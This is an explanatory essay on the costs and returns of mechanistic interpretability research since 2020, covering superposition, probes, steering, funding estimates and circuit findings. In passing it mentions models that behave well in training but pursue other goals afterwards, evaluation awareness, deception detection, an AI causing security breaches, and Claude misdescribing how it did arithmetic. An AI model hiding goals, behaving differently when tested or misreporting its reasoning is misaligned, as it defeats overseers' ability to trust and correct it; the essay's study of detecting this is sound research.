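# Returns on the large investment in mechanistic interpretability since 2020

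## What mechanistic interpretability promised, and what would count as a return

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. A neural network learns its rules from data instead of having them written by programmers, so its developers can build and sell it without knowing why it gives the answers it does. The field took its present shape in 2020, when a team at OpenAI began publishing essays on the insides of an image classifier. Since then it has drawn more researchers and money than most other work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Its supporters have justified the expense mainly on safety grounds.

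Some of the field's leading teams have since changed course. Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole models towards work it could check on today's systems. Anthropic's team also changed its priorities in 2026. Whether the investment produced a return depends on what the field set out to do and on what counts as a return.

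### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the products and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The numbers a network computes while processing an input are its activations. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, alternate layers of neurons with attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

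In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that people can learn to read a neural network's activations, even though a list of them looks like noise. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and proposed that its fundamental unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. Features, on their account, correspond to directions. If a layer has a thousand neurons, its activations at any moment are a thousand numbers, which define a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular mix of neurons, or sometimes a single neuron, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the network represents the feature.

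The weights connect features into circuits, sets of parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. It also has neurons that detect curves, and researchers could interpret their weights directly, because those running from an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one form the shape of the curve. Olah and colleagues checked this interpretation by setting all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, using only their understanding of how it worked. The handmade circuit behaved much like the trained one.

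### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are hard to analyze this way. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, rather than to some subtle feature they share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits hard to follow, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each combines 25 possible connections between meanings, which researchers cannot examine separately.

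The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using tiny networks whose true features they had chosen. Each network had to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list.

A network might have to store three features, A, B and C, in only two numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a flat sheet of paper, and each feature needs an arrow on that sheet. Only two arrows can be at right angles, so a third has to overlap with the others. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is three arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart, which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the stored point lies along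 that feature's arrow. If only A is present, at strength 1, the reading for A is correctly 1, but the readings for B and C are each −½ (the cosine of 120 degrees) instead of zero. This false signal is called interference. In this case, a final step that turns negative numbers into zero removes it. But when A and B are both present at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading by ½, so both are read as ½ instead of 1.

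Overlap therefore helps when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent and two rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets, dividing the squared length of its arrow by the sum of its squared overlaps with every arrow, including itself. For the triangle, that gives each feature 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two-thirds of a dimension. The benefit grows quickly with size, because a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

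*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. If a network represents more features than it has neurons (superposition), some neurons must respond to several features (polysemanticity). But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. A network could store two features in two neurons along the diagonals, so that both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are perpendicular and no information is lost.

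The hypothesis has held up fairly well. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for it as ample. The accompanying assumption, that individual neurons in language models are mostly useless as units of analysis, is now more doubtful. Earlier evidence had supported it. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be as sparse a set of building blocks as those from sparse autoencoders, the tool the field had most hoped would undo superposition. The interpretability company Goodfire went further in 2026, calling neurons "already clean". *Datasets Determine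 the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire could discard the weakest 92% of neuron activations while raising the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

Neither result refutes superposition, since a network can use few neurons on any one input while each neuron has several functions across many inputs. testingthewaters also asks which texts Goodfire used, and whether the neurons would be as readable on gibberish or on prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. Still, if neurons are readable after all, some of the effort to replace them was unnecessary.

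### Probes, steering vectors and black-box methods

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one chosen property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher records activations on a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones, for example, then fits the direction that best separates the two. The probe then classifies each new input by computing one weighted sum of its activations. Its accuracy depends on the examples used to build it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a hypothetical probe for the concept of a cat, where the recorded examples will miss some contexts and, in the worst case, the model has separate directions for cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor.

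A steering vector is also a direction, but researchers add it to the activations, or subtract it from them, while the model runs to change the model's behavior. One simple way to make a steering vector is to take the average activations on one kind of text and subtract the average on another. Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to counter evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which the Google DeepMind team sets out its new approach, uses this as its motivating example.

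Probes and steering vectors are white-box methods, which need access to the model's internals. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs, its outputs and any reasoning it writes out. Examples include grading a model's replies to thousands of hostile prompts and reading its written reasoning for signs of a plan. Developers already had black-box methods, so a white-box method has to improve on them to be worth its cost.

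### The original safety argument

*Zoom In* argued mostly for a new natural science, and likened the study of single neurons to the arrival of the microscope in biology. The argument from safety came soon after, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which compared the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. If researchers could do this for a language model, the paper argued, they might have a more systematic way to explain current safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of powerful future models.

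The reasoning behind these hopes is clearest in a 2021 call for research that Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, wrote for Open Philanthropy. He divided safety failures into known and unknown problems. Developers can foresee a known problem or see it in the model's behaviour, so testing will catch it and human feedback can plausibly fix it. An unknown problem is one that nobody thought to test for. For example, a model might behave well on everything resembling its training data but fail on other inputs. In the extreme case, it might behave well because it understands that it is in training, and pursue other goals afterwards.

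Software engineers also cannot test for everything that can go wrong, so they narrow the gap by reading the code. A network's weights are something like the machine instructions of a very complicated program. Proponents argue that if researchers could translate the weights into algorithms that people can follow, auditors could review a model as they review software.

Olah had some evidence that such a review could reveal things the reviewers were not looking for. Researchers who examined CLIP, a model that links images with text, had found neurons related to religion, mental health, pregnancy and other traits that bias audits seldom covered. One LGBT-related neuron raised the probability of the phrase "I feel accepted". These findings fall far short of catching a model that hides its goals.

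He also explained why polysemantic neurons threatened the plan. An auditor who finds a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron has found bias, but nobody can act on the discovery that a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) set a more demanding goal of being confident that a model would *never* do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. It described a complete list of the model's features as a large step towards that goal. Any model that knows about the world has to represent deception somehow, so the useful claim would be that none of its deception features takes part in certain circuits, not that it has no such features. The paper added that an explanation valid only for a narrow class of texts would not be enough, since a safety claim has to cover every input,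 including unfamiliar ones.

The benefits of interpretability therefore do not grow steadily as researchers understand more of a model. A single well-understood circuit may be enough to explain one known problem, but a partial list of features does not provide a proportionate guarantee of safety. Much of the later disagreement stems from this difference. Ambitious interpretability is the attempt to understand most or all of a model's computation, and it may contribute little to safety until it is nearly complete. Researchers who pursue pragmatic interpretability work on specific safety problems, use whatever method works, and judge their progress by measurable tasks.

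Early researchers acknowledged how far they had to go. In 2021 the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters, and Olah estimated that roughly 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, the best-understood network, were understood. The transformers that Elhage and colleagues studied that year had at most two layers, against 96 in GPT-3, and lacked the neuron layers that hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The researchers described the benefits as what could follow "if this were possible", not as a guarantee. It is fair to ask how much closer the investment has brought the field to meeting that condition.

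### Four kinds of return

Arguments about the field often go wrong because one person is talking about discoveries and another about safer products. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says he thinks interpretability has plainly helped people build better models, but that he still has no success story for safety. Four kinds of return should be assessed separately.

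*Scientific knowledge* means true and testable statements about how networks compute. *Zoom In* set a reasonable standard for it, that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. testingthewaters proposes also checking whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does.

*A tool that beats a baseline* does some downstream task better or more cheaply than the simpler method it would replace. A downstream task is one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. A detector that catches 95% of harmful requests does not meet this standard if an ordinary text classifier catches 96% for a tenth of the price. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary, mentions the general criticism that the field's advanced methods often do no better than simple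 data analysis.

*A changed decision* means a developer trained a model differently, or delayed, altered or withheld it, because of an interpretability finding. Success in the laboratory does not guarantee this. Potts notes that when GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people spotted the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. Nobody is publicly known to have traced the problem to a circuit.

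*Spillovers outside safety* include better model designs, commercial products and help to other sciences. Their value depends on who funded the research. A company may welcome a faster architecture, while a donor who wanted to reduce AI risks may see it as no benefit, or even as harmful.

The discovery of induction heads scores very differently on these measures. An induction head is a component of a transformer's attention layers that continues repeated patterns. For example, if a first name and surname appeared together earlier in a text and the first name appears again, the head copies the surname from the earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the weights of a two-layer model, and the result rates very highly as scientific knowledge. It also had a spillover, as Potts credits the discovery with leading to better state space models, a family of alternatives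 to the transformer. The original finding scores zero on changed decisions, because it concerned a toy model that nobody was going to release and gave no one a reason to hold back or retrain a real one.

Each of these returns can also look larger than it was. The *counterfactual return* is what the spending added beyond what would have happened anyway. For example, Elhage and colleagues say that the idea of superposition was not new. Earlier researchers had proposed something like it for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, and mathematicians had long studied the related problem of compressed sensing. The 2022 paper added a clear demonstration and a theory of when superposition occurs. Its counterfactual return is the value of those two contributions, minus the value of whatever other researchers would soon have worked out on their own.

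Probes raise the same difficulty. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described probing as an existing line of research, distinct from their own mechanistic approach, so a safety monitor built on a linear probe cannot be credited entirely to the circuits programme. Credit for the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to assign. Nanda cites this case because simple steering worked better than more complex methods. If that is right, the money spent on the complex methods produced a return here only to the extent that it helped researchers find the simple method or trust it.

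## How much money, staff and computing went in

Mechanistic interpretability probably cost around $100 million in 2025, though the true figure could be three times higher or lower. The estimate is this uncertain because AI companies employ many of the researchers and don't publish what they spend on them. Charities and investors do announce their contributions. The most practical way to estimate the rest is to multiply the number of researchers by a plausible cost for each.

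### Grants from charities

In 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, issued a call for proposals that offered up to $1 million per project, normally for no more than two years. Interpretability was one of four research directions, alongside measuring and forecasting risks, improving the human feedback used to train models, and making models truthful. Olah (2021) wrote the part of the call titled *Interpretability*, which set the goal of completely reverse-engineering a modern network. Every successful project was supposed to bring that goal closer.

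The awards followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives only a combined total of $14.5 million for all the directions, but its list of recipients allows a rough estimate of interpretability's share. Six of the 24 people listed worked on interpretability, including David Bau of Northeastern University and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto. The six shared about $3.6 million if all recipients received the same amount, or $6 million if each of the six received the call's normal maximum. Another Open Philanthropy version of the page has a total of $15.7 million and includes Surya Ganguli of Stanford among the interpretability researchers, which would raise the estimate slightly.

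Later grants went to interpretability alone, and Bau's lab received three of them. The smallest, Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, funded Sam Marks's postdoctoral position in 2023. Open Philanthropy also supported a group under Atticus Geiger, which used the money for research, free course materials and a mentorship program. These four grants add up to $2.5 million. Adding the estimated share of the 2022 awards brings the total to between $6 million and $9 million. This total excludes any interpretability projects funded under Open Philanthropy's broader 2025 call for technical safety research.

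Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy, is a more recent funder. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. Applicants had to develop ways to detect and reduce deceptive behavior in AI models. This aim was narrower than Olah's because a project could achieve it without explaining a whole network.

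### Venture capital

Private investors have put far more into one company, Goodfire, than these grants provided to the whole field. Goodfire is a San Francisco startup that builds tools for examining and editing the insides of AI models. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the company's first funding round in August 2024. Co-founder Tom McGrath had previously started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

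Eight months later Goodfire raised another $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, with Anthropic taking part, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025). In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in its third and largest round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The three rounds add up to $207 million. Torrence's Bloomberg story, *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, puts the company's total funding at $209 million, so about $2 million probably came in outside the announced rounds.

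Olah suggested in 2021 that fully understanding even one serious network "might make society much more willing to invest". Investors put money in before anyone had reached that understanding. In July 2025 Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, and Goodfire raised most of its money after that.

Some of this support came from inside the field. Menlo Ventures' seed investment in Goodfire came from the Anthology Fund, which Menlo leads jointly with Anthropic, according to Menlo's *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. Anthropic had its own interpretability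 team and a commercial interest in the results, so its investment is weaker evidence of the field's value than an outsider's would be.

The table lists the announced grants and investments.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | 24 named recipients, six of them in interpretability | $14,459,002 for all directions |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Bau's lab, for two years | $562,128 |
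| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Bau's lab, for one postdoctoral position | $116,072 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Bau's lab, for two years | $1,095,017 |
| Date not given | Open Philanthropy | Geiger's group, for two years | $737,000 |
| August 2024 | Lightspeed Venture Partners and others | Goodfire, seed round (Deng) | $7 million, no valuation announced |
| April 2025 | Menlo Ventures, Anthropic and others | Goodfire, Series A (Goodfire) | $50 million, no valuation announced |
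| February 2026 | B Capital and others | Goodfire, Series B (SiliconANGLE) | $150 million, at a $1.25 billion valuation |
| May 2026 (deadline) | Schmidt Sciences | Projects from an open call | $300,000 to $1 million each |

The sum of the last column is not a measure of spending on AI safety. A funding round gives a company money to spend over several years, and a valuation is the price investors put on the whole company. Goodfire had raised less than $60 million before February 2026, which limits what it could have spent on research by then. It also spends money on purposes other than safety. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a commercial platform and scientific work with partners such as the Mayo Clinic.

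Grants and startup investment also had different alternative uses. In Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, interpretability projects competed directly with projects on human feedback and truthfulness, so a grant to one left less for the others. Goodfire's investors wanted a profitable company. Without Goodfire, most of them would probably have invested in another startup, and little of their money would have reached other alignment research.

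### OpenAI's dealings with Goodfire

OpenAI explored buying Goodfire in 2026 for more than $5 billion, at least four times Goodfire's valuation that February, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI.

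The talks covered a partnership as well as a purchase. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, so OpenAI was considering an expensive way to regain expertise it had once employed.

No sale followed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that Goodfire declined the offer because it thought it could be more valuable another way. Since nobody paid the $5 billion, it does not count as investment in the field. The offer does show that OpenAI's leaders expected interpretability, or the people who do it, to be very useful after a serious incident, though it doesn't show whether they were right.

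OpenAI and Goodfire announced a smaller arrangement on November 16, 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four outside organizations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyze the models' internals. The researchers will mainly monitor and debug training runs and work to improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

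Mowshowitz comments that Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work. The comparison with METR supports him. METR will set its own priorities, within agreed limits, as it looks for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire's task is closer to helping OpenAI's engineers do their jobs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the whole program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised outside evaluators.

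Contract work may be the more interesting outcome for judging the field's returns, because an AI company that brings in interpretability researchers to debug its training runs has a practical reason to notice whether they help. The agreement is too recent to show whether they do.

### From headcount to cost

Announced grants and investments leave out most of what AI companies spend on their own teams, so the number of researchers is another useful measure of investment. Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had grown to "a couple of hundred people". Five years earlier, it had a handful of researchers.

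Multiplying the number of researchers at companies by the yearly cost of each, including pay, computing and a share of the managers, offices and equipment, gives an estimate of what companies spend. Adding the same calculation for universities and nonprofit organizations, where researchers cost less, gives the total. This method covers all researchers, whoever pays them, including academics on government grants, who do not appear in the table of grants and investments.

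All the inputs in the next table are assumptions. Nanda's phrase could reasonably mean 150 to 300 people, depending on how one counts students and part-time researchers. Nobody has published how many of them work at companies, so the three cases use different splits. For researchers outside companies, the one useful check is the $116,072 that Open Philanthropy paid for a postdoctoral position. If that covered about a year, $100,000 to $200,000 per person is a sensible range. The figures for company researchers are much less certain because pay at AI companies is high and varies widely.

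| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at companies | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Yearly cost of each | $400,000 | $800,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Researchers elsewhere | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly cost of each | $100,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total per year** | **$30 million** | **$95 million** | **$320 million** |

In the middle case, companies spend $80 million (100 × $800,000) and everyone else spends $15 million (100 × $150,000). The highest total is more than ten times the lowest, so these figures give only an order of magnitude, about $100 million a year.

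The cost of computing is the hardest to estimate. Some projects study small models and need only a few chips, but others need far more. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, took more than a fifth as much computing as the training of GPT-3. By February 2026, Goodfire was recording activations from a model with a trillion parameters, 20 million times as many as in the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered by 2021. A company that ran many experiments on that scale could spend more on computing than on salaries, and its cost per researcher might then exceed the high case.

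The same approach gives a rough total for the years since 2020. Suppose the field grew by the same percentage each year, from 10 people in 2020 to 200 in 2025. Its yearly size would then have been about 10, 18, 33, 60, 110 and 200 people, or roughly 430 years of work in total. At the middle case's average of $475,000 per person per year, the total is about $200 million by the end of 2025. The low and high cases give about $70 million and $640 million. Given their assumptions, these totals are probably a little high, because they apply 2025 costs to earlier years, when pay was lower and experiments were smaller. Almost half of the estimated work took place in 2025, so the field has had little time to produce results from much of the money.

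Spending in 2026 may have been higher still. If Goodfire spends its latest $150 million evenly over three years, that alone is $50 million a year, more than half the middle estimate for the entire field in 2025.

If the middle estimate is roughly right, the Open Philanthropy grants in the table make up less than a twentieth of the total. Companies paid for most of the research. Anyone who argues that the money should have gone elsewhere is therefore mainly criticizing what AI companies asked their researchers to do, and only to a small extent how donors spent their budgets.

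### Is it the most heavily funded alignment agenda?

People sometimes describe mechanistic interpretability as the best-funded approach to AI alignment, and some evidence suggests this is true. No other approach in the funding record above has received close to Goodfire's $207 million. Nanda, who has spent years recruiting people into the field, told Wiblin that it is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, although he thinks it still needs people.

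Interpretability did not have the same lead in grants. Among the recipients that Open Philanthropy named in 2022, seven worked on human feedback, seven on truthful AI, and six on interpretability. That was early, and one funder's choices are weak evidence about the companies, but interpretability did not dominate from the start.

How interpretability's cost compares with that of other alignment research depends mostly on what counts as alignment research. The clearest example is learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Open Philanthropy treated improvements to this technique as alignment research in its 2021 call, and the technique does make models follow their developers' intentions more closely. It also makes them more pleasant and useful, so companies would pay for it even if they had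 no interest in safety. If all of that training counts as alignment research, including the computing and the paid human raters, it has almost certainly cost far more than interpretability.

If only research whose main purpose is safety counts, the case that interpretability received the most investment is much stronger. But testing models for dangerous behavior or monitoring them while they work could also have received the most, and AI companies don't publish a breakdown of those costs either. This narrower definition also excludes part of Goodfire's budget, since the company's work on biology and commercial model design is not mainly about safety.

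Interpretability is almost certainly among the largest alignment research programs that are separate from ordinary model training. It may well be the largest, but the public data are not enough to establish that.

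## What circuit research found

Researchers can now explain how language models do some narrow tasks, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence or adding two-digit numbers. They have tested these explanations by experiment, so circuit research has produced some of the field's clearest gains in scientific knowledge. But the explanations cover only a small part of what a large model does, and until recently each one took a lot of time to work out.

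### How researchers establish a circuit

*MechRL* (2026), a paper on automating this work, divides the usual procedure into three steps. Researchers first choose a behavior, collect prompts that produce it and pick a number that measures how strongly the model shows it. They then decide what to count as a part. A common choice is the attention head, one of several units that make up each attention layer. Finally, they disable parts that seem unnecessary for the behavior, checking the number each time, until only a small set is left.

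Researchers disable a part in two main ways. Ablation replaces its activations with zero, or with their average over many prompts. Activation patching replaces them with the same part's activations from a different prompt. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher could run it on "The Colosseum is in", record one head's activations, and insert them into the Eiffel Tower run. If the model then answers "Rome", the head carries information about the landmark. If the answer stays the same, the head may be irrelevant, or another part may do the same job.

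A linear probe might also detect the landmark in that head's activations, but only an intervention can show that the model uses the information.

### Early circuits

Researchers found the image-model circuits of 2020 mostly by reading weights. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that he and Olah misread one of these circuits, in which a car feature seemed to spread across dog neurons.

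In language models, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 depend on a second kind of head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. At the position of "Sally", the earlier head has already recorded that the previous word was "Aunt". The induction head matches the new "Aunt" to that record and raises the probability that "Sally" comes next. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues introduced a test for such heads that uses repeated sequences of random words. The sequences have no meaning, so a head that predicts the repetition must be following the pattern.

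Researchers could explain very small networks more completely. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network represented each number as an angle, using its sine and cosine, and combined two numbers with the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. Sums of 113 or more wrap around because angles repeat after a full circle. This explained nearly all of the network's behavior, though modular addition was its only task.

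### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early general-purpose language model with 144 attention heads. They studied unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary", the indirect object.

The measure of success was the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

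To disable a head, they gave it activations from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removed the clue that one name appears twice and left the rest of the sentence's structure intact. They then worked backwards from the answer:

1. They patched each head's direct contribution to the output. Three heads near the end of the model turned out to raise the score of "Mary" the most. These "name movers" attended mainly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to. In a separate test, the copied name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.
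2. They looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Patching the inputs to the name movers pointed to four earlier heads that reduce their attention to "John".
3. They traced what those four heads rely on. Two heads connect the second "John" directly to the first, and two induction heads do so by another route. The signal they pass on is mostly the position of the first "John", and only to a small extent the name itself.

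The model therefore follows roughly the rule a person might write down: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The circuit has 26 heads, including some that make the right answer less likely, perhaps to prevent overconfident predictions.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit alone by disabling every other head. The score difference fell only from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance. They use the term "faithfulness" for how closely a circuit matches the full model's performance.

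A faithful circuit can still leave out important parts. When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the job. They therefore also tested completeness. If *F* is the average score difference, *M* the full model and *C* the circuit, then removing any set of heads *K* from both should leave them performing similarly:

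|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every *K*.

The circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst set, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's entire effect. The study also did not explain the neuron layers, although the model cannot do the task without them.

The circuit predicted a new kind of mistake. If the model picks the name that appears only once, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, so the result is better evidence of understanding than of usefulness.

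Other researchers traced a few more circuits by hand in 2023. *MechRL* recounts how Conmy and colleagues automated the search for important parts that year with a method called ACDC, but people still had to work out what each part did.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are convenient to study, but a single head does many unrelated jobs in different texts. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that uses much smaller parts, called features, and works on one prompt at a time. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features are active on the prompt and how they affect one another and the answer.

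In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a replacement model, which kept the original model's attention layers but replaced its neuron layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each transcoder feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and helps reproduce the output of that layer's neurons and those of all later layers. Training penalizes inaccurate copying and having many features active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word).

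The best replacement for a smaller test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

To study a particular prompt, researchers add error nodes, which make up the difference between the replacement model's values and the original's. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine which tokens each attention head draws information from, at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but it may compute that output differently.

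Fixing these parts makes it simple to calculate the edges. The effect of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a* is how active the source is and *w* is the total weight of the paths between them. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, for example, it contributes 1.5. The target's input is the sum of all such contributions.

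A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A program removes the less influential nodes, which typically cuts the total number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. Researchers then group similar features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a direct path from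 Dallas to Austin.

### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude plans rhymes before it writes a line of verse, even though it writes one token at a time. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder missed some features.

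Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 was also unexpected. One path through the graph estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school of carrying the 1. The graph showed no sign of that method, so Claude's explanation did not accurately describe its computation.

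The same feature appeared in texts that don't look like arithmetic. It helped Claude predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995.

The interventions mostly supported this account of addition but showed that it was incomplete. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have made it answer 92 (6 plus 6), but it answered 91.

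These examples were chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but add that the figure is hard to pin down.

Many of the failures involve attention. On a prompt about visiting Aunt Sally, the graph shows that Claude predicted "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that name. Researchers had explained this mechanism in small models in 2021, so on this example the new method was a step backwards. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns four months later. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now offers another extension, built by the research group OpenMOSS for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

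### Circuits made of neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and its errors leave gaps in every graph. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that researchers can trace circuits through the model's own neurons instead. In the open model Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's ability to match a verb to its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is").

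This result differs from Anthropic's, in which transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but the two studies selected neurons differently. Anthropic kept the neurons with the strongest activations, while Arora and colleagues kept those with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues also measured each neuron's activation before the layer mixes the neurons together, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

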